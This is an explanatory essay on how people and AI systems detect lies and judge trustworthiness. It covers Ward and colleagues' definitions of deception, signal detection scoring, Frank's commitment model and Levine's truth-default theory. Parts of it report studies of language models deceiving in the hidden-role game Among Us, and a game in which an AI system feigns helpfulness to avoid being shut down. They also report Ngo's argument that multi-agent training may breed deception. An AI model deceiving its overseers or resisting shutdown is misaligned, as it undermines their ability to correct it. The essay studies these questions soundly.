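# Social intuitions for detecting deception and trustworthiness, and whether AI systems could learn them

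## What detecting deception means and how it is scored

Detecting deception means judging whether another person or machine is trying to make you believe something false. Psychologists have long studied this ability in people, mostly by playing them recordings of liars and truth-tellers and counting how often they judge correctly. AI researchers took it up more recently. AI systems now interact with people and with one another in settings where one side can gain by deceiving the other, and a system that has dealt with many deceivers might learn to recognise them, much as people believe they do.

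Suppose a stranger messages a buyer, claiming to have forty used laptops, all working, at half the usual price, and promising to ship them once a deposit arrives. The buyer, a person or a program acting for a company, has no history with the seller and must answer by tonight. Deciding whether to believe the offer involves at least four questions, and their answers can differ.

- Is the statement false? Perhaps six of the laptops are dead. That alone doesn't make the seller a liar, who may never have switched them on.
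- Does the seller mean to mislead? A seller can do this with true sentences only. "Nobody has ever returned one" is true of someone who has never sold one.
- Is the seller hiding a role? The stranger may be moving stolen goods, or collecting price information for a competitor. People with a hidden role can tell the truth nearly all the time, and it makes good cover.
- Will the seller ship? Someone can mean every word on Monday and take a better offer on Tuesday. Nobody lied. The buyer misjudged the seller's trustworthiness, which is the disposition to keep faith with a partner when breaking it would pay.

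A lie is a statement that the speaker believes false and makes so that someone else will believe it. Deception is wider: any act or statement, true or false, meant to cause a false belief that serves the deceiver. Usage varies between papers. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), a study of language models playing a game of hidden roles, defines deception in nearly this way but gives hallucination (a model producing a falsehood with no aim of misleading anyone) as an example of lying without deception. This is a little odd, since the paper's own definition of lying requires intent. Under the definitions above, a hallucination is a false statement but neither a lie nor deception.

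These distinctions matter because an experiment can seem to measure one thing while measuring another. In the game that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used, two "impostors" hide among five "crewmates", and the label for deceptive behaviour correlates very closely with being an impostor. A detector that had learned to identify impostors would therefore score almost as well as one that had learned to identify deception, even though impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust.

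### What intuition means here

A social intuition is a fast judgement about another agent, made without a rule that the judge can state. One example is the buyer's feeling, on reading the message, that something is off. That feeling may well rest on cues, which are observable features of speech or behaviour that may differ between liars and truth-tellers, such as haste about the deposit. But the buyer couldn't list the cues or say how much each one counted. A neural network's fast judgement also fits the definition, which doesn't require the network to feel anything.

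Such a judgement can be innate, present before any relevant experience. An agent can also learn it by making judgements, finding out what was true, and adjusting. Or it can copy the judgement from others, as a child does when adults warn it about strangers, and as a language model may do when it trains on human writing about swindlers. Learning by adjusting requires feedback, which is scarce in cases of deception. For example, the buyer who turns the offer down never finds out whether the laptops worked. Copying avoids that problem, but the agent also copies the source's mistakes.

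Football offers a small example of how people might learn to detect deception. In the experiment reported in *Brain regions concerned with the identification of deceptive soccer moves*, higher-skilled men were better at telling deceptive moves from normal ones. This fits learning from experience, but people who already read feints well may also be more likely to become good at football. In *Deceptively simple*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) speculate that practice or vigilance in everyday life may build up a model of deceptive behaviour, probably an implicit one, which a person then uses both to lie and to judge others.

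### A definition that fits machines

Belief and intent are awkward words for software. Nobody has settled whether a program believes anything, and a test for deception shouldn't have to wait until someone does. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, get round this by defining both terms through behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of a game, with probabilities attached, in which arrows show what each variable depends on and what each player can see when it decides. In their sense an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known it to be false. An agent intends to influence something if that influence was the reason for its decision, so that it would have decided otherwise had the effect already been in place. An agent S then deceives a target T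 about a proposition when three conditions hold:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and the proposition is false.
3. S does not believe the proposition.

The paper's running example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target then attacks or holds back. The signaller gains 2 for escaping attack and 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The target gains 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. If the target attacks only when the signaller retreats, a weak signaller gets 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends. Since both types defend, the target can't tell them apart and holds back, which is the right choice nine times in ten. When the signaller is weak, it has deceived the target,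 because it defended in order to prevent an attack, the target acted as though the signaller were strong and would have attacked had it known otherwise, and the signaller's behaviour did not depend on its being strong.

Two examples fail to meet the conditions for deception. In the first, a submarine crew honestly reports the position of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the other crew forms a false belief. The sender did not intend that belief, so there was no deception. In the second, a tennis umpire whose eyesight is 99% accurate calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire intended the player to believe the call but also believed it, so this was not deception either.

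The second condition requires the target to end up with the false belief, so a lie that the target sees through doesn't count as deception. This definition doesn't work for scoring detectors, because the lies a target detected would be excluded. Scoring has to include failed attempts. The definition that Wright and colleagues take from the psychologist Aldert Vrij does include them, since it covers "a successful or unsuccessful deliberate attempt". Ward and colleagues also concede that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions. To check a belief in their sense, one must know what the agent would have done with different information. One can at least try this with software, by resetting the program and running it again with the fact in view, but not with a person such as a laptop seller.

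Deception can also be defined by incentives alone, without reference to beliefs. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a game in which an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences or not, and only the system knows which. It can help or refuse to help, and the human can then shut it down or leave it on. The system's payoff for staying on is ten times its payoff for acting according to its type, so it helps whichever type it is, and the human leaves it on. Under the paper's definition, the system has an incentive to deceive, roughly because the human would have acted differently after seeing its type directly. The game contains no false statements for a lie detector to catch. The definition is deliberately broad, and covers omissions and even denying someone information that the deceiver doesn't have either.

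### How to score a judge

Scoring starts from ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether a statement was a lie. Wright and colleagues had 51 adults record their opinions in a questionnaire, which supplied the ground truth, and then argue aloud, for about 20 seconds at a time, for either their real opinions or false ones. Gunderson and ten Brinke (2021), in *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, used videos of people pleading for the return of a missing relative. Courts later convicted half of these people of murdering the relative, on strong physical evidence. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had a second language model grade each move in the game, and checked by hand that its yes-or-no labels were correct. This is the weakest ground truth of the three, because the label is itself a judgement about deception.

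The judge then calls each statement a lie or a truth. The hit rate is the share of lies that the judge calls lies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of truths that the judge calls lies. Accuracy is the share of all calls that are right. Here are two judges who each hear 100 lies and 100 truths:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Lies called lies | 60 | 30 |
| Truths called lies | 40 | 15 |
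| Accuracy | 60% | 57.5% |
| d-prime | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Bias (c) | 0 | 0.78 |

Judge B is just as good at telling lies from truths, but needs to be more suspicious before calling something a lie. As a result, B has lower accuracy and catches half as many liars.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates these two things. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, name lie detection among its uses. Suppose that every statement leaves the judge with some amount of suspicion. Lies arouse a bit more on average, but the two spreads overlap, and the judge says "lie" whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more lies and also accuses more honest people. To do better on both counts at once, the judge must reduce the overlap itself. The measure d-prime is the distance between the two averages,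 in standard deviations:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.4) is about −0.25. For Judge A this gives 0.25 − (−0.25), or 0.51 before rounding. For Judge B it gives −0.52 − (−1.04), which comes to the same. The average lie strikes either of them as about half a standard deviation more suspicious than the average truth, which isn't much. (People in experiments average about 54% accuracy, by the figure that Wright and colleagues report, so both judges are above the usual run.)

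Judge B believed 155 of the 200 statements, which shows a strong truth bias, the tendency to judge more statements true than are true. The usual measure of bias is c, which is minus the average of the two z values. When a hit means a lie judged to be a lie, positive c means truth bias. Wright and colleagues reverse the sign in one sentence, contradicting their own formula and results.

The pleas for missing relatives show why skill and bias are worth separating. Gunderson and ten Brinke found no significant difference in d-prime between adults averaging 74 years of age (0.60) and adults averaging 19 (0.40). The older group had a much stronger truth bias, with a c of 0.44 against 0.12. People with a stronger truth bias made larger hypothetical donations to the murderers, although the two age groups gave similar amounts overall. If the age groups differ in threshold rather than skill, training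 older people to notice cues would be the wrong remedy.

Accuracy also has the weakness of depending on the base rate, the share of lies among the statements (or of untrustworthy agents among partners). If only 20 of the 200 statements are lies, Judge A still gets 60% right, but Judge B's accuracy rises to 79.5% with no gain in skill, and someone who believes every statement gets 90%. The base rate also affects how many of a detector's alarms are false in practice.

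D-prime is independent of bias only if judges' suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread, for both lies and truths. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers cannot check this from yes-or-no answers. D-prime also breaks down when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. In the study of pleas, each participant saw six liars and six truth-tellers, so a perfect score was quite possible. The researchers replaced rates of 1 and 0 with 0.99 and 0.01, which gives a perfect judge a d-prime of 4.65. The more common fix that Stanislaw and Todorov describe, which adjusts by half a trial, would give the same judge 2.77. High d-prime values from so few trials are therefore somewhat suspect.

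Many machine detectors give a score instead of a verdict. One example is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect deception from a model's internal activations. The standard measure for such detectors is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the assumptions behind d-prime hold, both judges in the table have an AUROC of about 0.64. An AUROC below 0.5 means that truths tend to score higher than lies. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested one internal feature of a language model, labelled as marking contexts that involve deception, and found an AUROC of 0.182. They suggest that the feature may respond to deception as a topic under analysis rather than to the act. A user who has to accept or refuse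 an offer also needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't provide.

### Agents, training and two games

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. A language model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program describes the situation, the model picks an action, and the program carries it out and describes what happened before the model picks again. The actions may include talking, voting or paying a deposit.

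In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to make whatever earned a high reward more likely. Reinforcement fine-tuning applies this to a language model that can already write, by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. The developers have to define success, but they don't have to specify how the system should achieve it.

In multi-agent training, an agent's reward depends on what other agents do, whether those agents are fixed or also learning. If being fooled lowers an agent's reward, training pushes it to detect deception. Training also creates pressure to deceive. Ward and colleagues cite a negotiation program that learned to deceive by playing against itself, without anyone designing it to.

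Much of the work on language models uses social deduction games, in which some players hide their roles and the others try to identify those players. In Werewolf, a moderator deals secret roles. A few players are werewolves and know one another, and the rest are villagers who know only their own role. Each night the werewolves choose someone to kill, and one villager, the seer, learns whether a player of their choice is a werewolf. Each day the survivors talk and then vote one player out. The villagers win when no werewolves remain, and the werewolves win when they equal the villagers in number. Many groups add other roles, such as a doctor who can protect someone at night.

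Avalon divides five to ten players into a good side and a smaller evil side, and nobody is eliminated during the game. In the basic game, the evil players know who their teammates are. A leader proposes a team for a quest, and everyone votes openly on it. If the vote passes, each team member secretly plays a success or failure card. One failure card normally fails the quest, though in larger groups the fourth quest requires two. Evil wins if three quests fail or if the players reject five teams in a row. Good needs three successful quests, but evil still wins if it can then identify Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil. Merlin therefore has to steer the others without seeming to know too much, so the good side also has something to hide.

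Detection is easier to study in both games than in the laptop offer. Every player knows roughly how many people are lying, which gives an approximate base rate, and the cards show each player's true role. Avalon also leaves a public record of votes and failed quests, from which a careful player can work out a good deal without reading anyone's manner.

There are three main views on how well people or machines can make such judgements. One is that detecting deceivers is a skill an agent can learn by living or training among others who sometimes deceive. Another is that lies show too few signs for anyone to detect them reliably, and that liars who get caught adapt to show even fewer. The third is that the buyer should check the seller's record and inspect the laptops instead of studying the message, because records and inspection work better than impressions.

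## The view that detection is a skill learned among other agents

The best-developed case for this view starts with honest people rather than liars. Honesty persists, even among people leaving tips in restaurants they'll never visit again. Yet it ought to cost money and gradually die out, because an honest person passes up chances to cheat that a dishonest one takes. The economist Robert Frank proposed in a 1987 article, and developed in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988), that honest people do well because others can recognise them and prefer to deal with them. If he is right, people must have some ability to recognise honesty, and that ability must have been worth having.

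### Why it can pay to blush

Frank's argument builds on a story by Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper loses his nerve and would like to release his hostage, who gladly promises not to go to the police. Both know that the hostage will have no reason to keep this promise once free, so the kidnapper reluctantly kills him, which neither of them wanted. Schelling suggests that the hostage could confess to a crime, or commit one on the spot, so that the kidnapper can blackmail him into silence. The kidnapper and hostage face what economists call a commitment problem, in which people would gain by binding themselves now to do something they will later want to get out of.

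A conscience can serve the same purpose as the guilty secret. Someone who would feel wretched about breaking a promise will keep it even if nobody could punish them. But this helps only if the other party knows about the conscience, and anyone can claim to have one. Frank therefore relies on signs that accompany emotion and are hard to produce at will, such as tone of voice, facial expression and eye movements. A blush may expose a lie, as Frank (1987) observes in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, but a reputation as a blusher is a great advantage when people need one another's trust.

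Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, think that researchers have underrated this idea. They point out that refusing to cheat lowers a person's payoff, but being committed to refusing can raise it, because other people treat a committed person differently. The same reasoning covers less attractive traits, since people hesitate to cheat someone who will take revenge whatever the consequences. The mechanism doesn't require family ties or repeated dealings, but others must be able to tell who is committed. They might see it in a person's face or hear about it from a neighbour, and Akdeniz and van Veelen count models of reputation as fitting the idea. So even if commitment explains honesty, it doesn't follow that people read honesty from one another's manner.

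### How many cheats survive

Some small numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that people pair off for joint ventures, that each venture happens once, and that nobody can punish a cheat afterwards. Each person is by nature either a cooperator or a defector. Your payoff depends on your own type and your partner's:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 4 | 0 |
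| You defect | 6 | 2 |

If everyone could tell cooperators from defectors without effort, cooperators would pair up and get 4 each. Defectors would be left with one another, get 2 each, and die out, assuming that the more successful type becomes more common. If nobody could tell them apart, pairing would be random, defectors would always do better by 2, and cooperators would die out.

Now suppose that scrutinising possible partners reduces a cooperator's payoff by 1 but guarantees finding a fellow cooperator. The cooperator then gets 4 − 1 = 3. Without scrutiny, a cooperator gets 4 with probability h, the share of cooperators in the population, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4h. Scrutiny is therefore worthwhile when 4h is less than 3, which means h is below 75%.

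When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they scrutinise potential partners and get 3 each, while defectors get 2, so cooperators become more common. Above 75%, cooperators stop scrutinising. At 76%, for example, they average 3.04 and defectors average 5.04, so defectors become more common. The population therefore moves back towards 75% cooperators from either side.

Detection stays imperfect there even though scrutiny, in this version, is always accurate. When a quarter of the population are cheats, checking a stranger is only just worth the price, and if cheats become any rarer, people grow careless. A buyer who has dealt with twenty honest laptop sellers in a row has little reason to open the next box. Cheaper scrutiny reduces the share of cheats but doesn't eliminate them. At a price of 0.4 instead of 1, the population settles at 90% cooperators instead of 75%. *The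 Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short teaching note by Frank, states more generally that the share of defectors rises with the cost of detecting character.

In the 1987 article, detection is fallible as well as costly. Each person gives off a sign of trustworthiness that is higher on average for honest people but partly random. An honest person looks at a partner's sign and chooses between a venture that requires trust and a safe one that doesn't. A Japanese review of the article, 鵜野 (2021), *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, works through a case in which the sign averages 3 for honest people and 2 for dishonest ones, with a standard deviation of 1 before trimming the tails. The d-prime is therefore roughly 1, twice Judge A's. The safe venture pays 2, while the one that requires trust pays 3 each to two honest partners, 4 to a cheat with an honest partner, and 1 to the victim, so an honest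 person should take the risk only if the partner is at least 50% likely to be honest.

When a partner's sign is 3, the average for an honest person, the right decision depends on how common honesty is. If 70% of the population is honest, there is an 81% chance that this partner is too, and the venture should go ahead. If only 30% is honest, the chance falls to 44% and the venture should not go ahead. A skilled judge therefore needs a good estimate of the base rate as well as the ability to read the sign, and a judge who learned in one population will make bad decisions in one with a different base rate.

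In this version each type spreads when it is rare, so neither an all-honest population nor an all-cheating one is stable. A few honest people in a population of cheats average about 2.14 against the cheats' 2, because some of them find one another. A few cheats in an honest population average about 3.7 against 3. The first honest people's small advantage comes from the trimmed tails, which leave about one honest person in seven with a stronger sign than any cheat can give, and only these people trust each other.

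Frank's model shows that honesty and the ability to spot it can survive together if the signs of honesty are hard to fake, which is a lot to assume. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, an admiring review of the book, doubts that emotion is very hard to fake, given how many psychopaths come across as trustworthy. Perhaps cheats stay rare because people eventually find them out and tell others, in which case reputation would explain most of what Frank attributes to facial expressions. The model can't show whether the signs are hard to fake, so that has to be tested by experiment.

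Frank's own experiment with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, in which students predicted who would cooperate after talking to them, supported his view, but other experiments have not. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell describe an arms race between reading other people's intentions and manipulating their beliefs, which either side could win but neither has to. They suggest that selection may have favoured manipulation more strongly, since a successful cheat earns more than anyone else in the game.

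To test this, they sat students in full view of one another and had them play games with payoffs ordered like those in the table. The first five games, against unknown partners, showed who tended to cooperate. In later games the students could choose whom to play. Myagkov and Orbell expected the students to choose no better than chance, but the students did worse, preferring partners who had never cooperated. In one set of sessions, these defectors had an 18% probability of being chosen by more than one student, against 12% for the most cooperative students. In another set, the probabilities were 22% and 3%. The most cooperative groups had only 13 and 14 people, so the exact figures don't mean much. The difference was in the same direction in both sets, though, and it is the opposite of what Frank's model requires.

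### Looking for cheats with cards

Frank's model leaves open how the mind detects a cheat. Cosmides and Tooby (2004) propose in *Knowing Thyself* that natural selection has equipped people with a mechanism specialised for detecting cheating, which they define as taking a benefit without meeting the condition attached to it. On this view, the learning happened mostly over evolutionary time, among ancestors who traded favours.

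Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people pick A and 4, or A alone, and typically fewer than a third get it right.

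In another version of the task, each card represents a customer. One side records whether the customer took a laptop and the other whether the customer paid, and the rule is "If you take a laptop, you must pay." The four visible sides read "took a laptop", "took nothing", "paid" and "did not pay". The logic is the same as before, but now most people correctly choose to check the customer who took a laptop and the one who did not pay. Cosmides and Tooby call rules of this kind social contracts, and well over half of participants usually answer correctly when given one. Cosmides found that this held even for strange rules from invented tribes, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

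When a rule is a contract, people seem to look for cheats rather than for violations of an if-then sentence, so contracts don't simply make people more logical. Suppose the rule is "If you pay, you get a laptop", and people have to look for customers who are cheating. They still tend to pick the cards "took a laptop" and "did not pay", although the logically correct cards are now "paid" and "did not take a laptop".

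Critics accept these results but dispute the explanation. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued in 1985 that people reason well about permissions in general, of which contracts are one kind. In *Relevance Theory Explains the Selection Task* (1995), Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued that people pick whichever cards the wording makes relevant. A story about cheats calls to mind the customer who takes a laptop without paying, who also happens to be the one breaking the rule. Sperber and colleagues also got high scores with rules unrelated to contracts by making the violating case stand out.

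Cosmides and Tooby reply that relevance can't explain much until someone explains why cheats come to mind so readily, and that a specialised mechanism would explain this. They also note that people perform worse on some permission rules, for instance when a violator gains nothing or breaks the rule by accident. If people were just good at reasoning about permissions, these differences shouldn't matter. They also studied a patient with brain damage who had trouble reasoning about social contracts but reasoned normally about safety rules such as "if you handle the chemical, wear gloves". This suggests separate mechanisms, though the evidence comes from only one patient. The reply seems stronger against Cheng and Holyoak than against Sperber and colleagues, who could say that a violator who gains nothing is simply less interesting.

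This dispute, however, has limited bearing on spotting liars. A person doing the card task knows the rule, can trust the information on the cards, and only has to choose which facts to check. The laptop buyer can't check the facts this way. A cheater-detection mechanism might lead the buyer to ask the useful question of whether this seller has ever taken a deposit and failed to ship, but it would not help the buyer judge whether the seller's message is sincere.

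### Learning whom to believe

People also learn after birth whom to trust. Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers*, had children watch one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly, for example by calling a ball a shoe. The adults then each gave a different name to an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds tended to accept the name given by the adult who had been right before, which psychologists call selective trust.

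The children learned from feedback about other agents at an early age. The feedback was unusually good because they already knew what a ball was. However, the test involved mistakes rather than lies. The children were in effect keeping a record of accuracy, which offers little protection against a competent swindler who takes care to be accurate until it is time to deceive.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) places such habits in a wider theory. People depend so heavily on what others tell them that misinformation, accidental or deliberate, is a constant risk. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening stopped being worthwhile. Sperber and colleagues argue that since people still talk and listen, they must have ways of filtering what they hear. Frank makes a similar argument about joint ventures.

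People filter both the source, by judging whether the speaker is knowledgeable and well-meaning, and the content, by checking whether it fits with what they already believe. This filtering is compatible with a strong truth bias. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a busy street, where people don't expect to bump into anyone but stay alert enough to step aside. Much of the filtering doesn't require a talent for reading someone's manner. An offer of forty working laptops at half price, with an answer due tonight, should make the buyer cautious however friendly the message sounds.

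### Extending the argument to AI systems

In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo makes a closely related argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's. He suggests that competition with other humans plausibly drove the development of deception and manipulation in people. If developers build AGI by training many agents together, those agents might likewise learn skills that have little to do with their official task, because the skills help them compete or cooperate. His example is language, which people acquired because it helped them leave descendants, the only thing evolution selected for. Developers instead trained GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, directly to produce text.

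Ngo was worried about dangerous skills and did not discuss detecting deception, but the same reasoning seems to apply, since agents gain by noticing when others try to deceive them. He also mentions autocurricula, in which competitors set one another challenges that stay at roughly the right difficulty. A detector trained this way would meet clumsy liars while it was bad at detection and more skilled ones as it improved. Ngo does not believe all eight claims as stated, and he presents these as plausible rather than established.

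In the comments on the post, one commenter pointed out that honesty also arose through interaction among humans, and so was somewhat optimistic. Another objected that honesty evolved because groups benefited when individuals had ways to commit themselves honestly or to make lying harmful to the liar. This commenter argued that an AI system trained by itself among humans would face no such pressure and would probably become deceptive. The first commenter answered that training many agents together might supply the pressure. The second replied that in nature, an act that harms the individual performing it can still spread that individual's genes if it helps close relatives, and that AI training need not work like that.

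Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that commitment can evolve without kinship, which offers a way round the last objection. But this can happen only where agents can already tell who is committed. Honesty would then depend on detection (or on reputation), and developers could not rely on training to produce honesty and detection in whichever order they preferred.

Spelled out for an AI system, the whole argument has four premises:

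1. An agent that deals with possible cheats earns more reward if it can tell who will cheat.
2. Cheats and honest partners differ in ways that the agent can observe.
3. The agent finds out often enough whether its judgements were right.
4. What it learns also works on new partners in new settings.

The first premise is often true, but an agent can also protect itself without judging anyone. In the example with noisy signs, it can choose the safe venture every time and collect 2. This is a good policy if cheats are common and the signs are weak, and training may well produce it. If cheats are very rare, trusting everyone works nearly as well as careful judgement. Someone who wants detection to emerge has to keep the share of cheats between these extremes.

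The comparison with human evolution looks weakest on observable differences between honest and dishonest agents. Frank's signs are useful because emotions affect the face and voice involuntarily. A language model has no face, and typing a false sentence takes it no more effort than typing a true one of the same length. Its internal activations may be the nearest equivalent to a blush, but trading partners don't normally see them. They can only judge what an agent says and whether it matches what the agent does. This could still be quite informative over a long game, but there may be very little to find in a single message.

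Feedback is easier to provide in training than in life, because a program can reveal every player's role when a game ends. But an agent can vote out an innocent player and still win, so a reward for winning doesn't show which judgements were mistaken. *AGIs as collectives*, another essay by Ngo, describes a further problem with training agents in teams. When one agent starts learning a new skill, it may disrupt its teammates, and the resulting fall in reward trains it to stop.

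A child grows up among relatives, friends, strangers and occasionally someone dishonest, all of whom differ from one another. Agents trained together may be much more alike, and Ngo notes that the members of a collective of AIs may even start off identical. An agent that learns to catch copies of itself lying may learn only its own habits of lying, so the skill may not carry over to new partners.

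### Three routes for a language model

A language model could acquire the skill by learning human judgement from text, by supervised training on labelled lies, or by multi-agent training. These routes depend on the four premises in different ways.

A model can absorb human judgement without encountering any cheats during training. Novels, court reports and complaints about online sellers contain a lot of experience with swindlers, and a model that predicts such text well has to pick up some of it. But people average only about 54% accuracy in lie-detection experiments, so their opinions on individual cases are not a promising source. Text about how a fraud turned out may be more useful than text about how the fraudster seemed.

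In supervised training, developers show the model many statements labelled as lies or not, and adjust the model until its answers match the labels. This gives direct feedback on every judgement, but whoever writes the labels has to know which statements are actually lies. The model also learns whatever distinguishes the labelled examples, which may not be deception. In the *Among Us* study, for instance, the label for deceptive behaviour nearly coincided with the role of impostor.

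Multi-agent training is the route closest to the view as its supporters usually describe it. It requires no labeled lies, because agents that misjudge their partners tend to lose. Researchers have tried it mainly in social deduction games. It is also the only one of these routes in which the liars can improve along with the detector, which makes the practice harder and removes easy cues.

Training one network to play both liar and detector also has a drawback for anyone who wants only the detector, because the training rewards the network for lying well whenever it plays the liar. Wright and colleagues speculated that people use a single model of deceptive behaviour both to lie and to judge others. If a network does the same, a developer could not easily train the detector without also training a better liar.

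## The view that lies show too little and liars adapt

Sceptics think that most liars don't give themselves away. They argue that people catch few lies by watching liars, that people don't learn well from everyday experience whom to trust, and that liars will copy any sign of honesty that works. If the sceptics are right, training a liar along with the detector matters more.

### Belief as the default

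The communication researcher Timothy Levine has developed the first of these arguments most fully. His article *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) sets out 14 propositions, beginning with how often people lie. Levine claims that most people are honest most of the time, and that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. When a representative national sample of 1,000 people reported how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, the most common answer was zero. Studies often give an average of one or two lies a day, but Markowitz (2022) calls this figure misleading, because most people report few lies or none while a small number report a great many. These figures depend on people reporting their lies honestly, so the true numbers may well be higher.

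Levine also argues that people believe most of what they hear, usually without considering the alternative. He calls this passive state the truth-default. It can cause truth bias, but so can thinking about whether to believe someone and deciding to do so. In an experiment by David Clare, participants heard true and false statements and then listed their thoughts. Fewer than 5% of those who had not yet been asked about honesty mentioned it. If Levine is right, laboratory studies understate how trusting people normally are, because asking participants whether someone is lying prompts them to consider the possibility.

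Levine writes on his website that he first saw truth bias as the product of flawed or lazy thinking, and later came to see it as useful. Talking would hardly be worth the trouble if listeners had to check every sentence, and believing people is usually correct because most of them are telling the truth. A formula that he developed with Hee Sun Park shows how much this matters:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

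In experiments, people correctly judge about 61% of truths and 47% of lies, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*. At those rates, overall accuracy is 54% if half of the statements are lies and 59.6% if a tenth are. Someone who believes every statement would be more accurate than these judges whenever more than about 55% of statements are honest.

In this defence of the default, every mistake counts as equally bad. But the laptop buyer might reasonably prefer turning away several honest sellers to losing one large deposit. So even if believing people is a good general habit, it may be a bad policy where lies are rare but very harmful. Levine accepts that it leaves people open to occasional deception.

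### What arouses suspicion

According to Levine, people lie for a reason, mostly when the truth would get in the way of something they want. Listeners know this, so an obvious motive to lie makes them suspicious. The theory therefore predicts that people will believe nearly all confessions but doubt many denials, since guilty people have a reason to deny what they did and innocent people rarely have a reason to confess. Levine and two colleagues found this pattern in three experiments.

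*How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* describes a similar result with statements about sexual harassment. Most participants who knew nothing about the background believed all the statements. Participants who were told about a possible motive to lie believed the statements less, except when the statement was of high quality. Telling participants that there was no motive to lie made little difference, which makes sense if they already assumed honesty.

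Motive is one of several triggers that can end the default. Others are a dishonest manner, a story that contradicts itself, a conflict with something the listener already knows, and a warning from someone else. A strong enough trigger makes the listener suspicious, and the listener then looks for evidence. Deciding that the speaker lied takes more evidence than becoming suspicious. Without that evidence, the listener may stay suspicious for a time but eventually goes back to believing the speaker. In the laptop example, the half-price offer could be a trigger, but the buyer might trust the seller again after a few friendly messages that reveal nothing new.

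Suspicion doesn't necessarily make people better at detecting lies. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel et al., 2020) argues that distrust can lead people to rely deliberately on false ideas about how liars behave. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) finds this explanation implausible. Most supposed cues to lying are useless rather than signs of honesty, so relying on them should produce accuracy near chance, not below it. He thinks careful thought improves accuracy when what the speaker says contains useful information, but neither he nor Stel et al. expect a suspicious person to do well by studying the speaker's manner.

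### How lies come to light

The theory's most direct challenge to social intuition concerns demeanour, the overall impression a person makes. Some people look honest and others don't, and this strongly affects whether people believe them. But in eight experiments, Levine and his colleagues found that looking honest had little to do with being honest. If so, people can share a strong intuition about someone's manner that doesn't help them tell whether that person is honest.

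Levine suggests that people do slightly better than chance because a few liars are transparent and nearly everyone catches them. The averages above fit this idea. Suppose that judges accuse 39% of both honest speakers and ordinary liars, but catch every transparent liar. They would then catch 47% of all lies if about 13% of liars were transparent. But the same averages could also arise if every liar gave away a little, so they can't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because practice might help people notice faint signs in every liar, but would do little for them if most liars showed no signs.

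Levine holds that people usually detect lies later, through a confession or evidence that contradicts the lie. In a 2002 study, Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had detected, and the vast majority had found out in one of these ways. *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (Sánchez and Masip, 2020) notes that people nevertheless believe they can detect deception from behaviour. The recall method favours Levine's conclusion somewhat, because someone who correctly sensed a lie but never confirmed it may not remember it as a lie they detected.

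In the last propositions, Levine argues that good detectors get people to say something informative instead of watching them closely. When he and his colleagues let experts question possible cheats freely, the experts judged more than 90% of cases correctly. Badly chosen questions can push accuracy below chance. Levine therefore agrees that detection can be a skill, one of asking questions and comparing the answers with known facts. An AI system that could only read a seller's opening message would have little opportunity to use that skill.

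Levine also rejects the evolutionary argument that because people evolved to deceive, they must have evolved to detect lies. He thinks deterrence is more efficient than detection. Parents teach children not to lie, and major religions and most legal systems prohibit deception. Frank's argument requires honest people to recognise one another before they deal, but deterrence works even if nobody notices the lie for a month, as long as the liar is then punished. This seems a serious alternative for people who live among neighbours. It works less well against a stranger who will take a deposit and disappear, or a program that can return under a new name.

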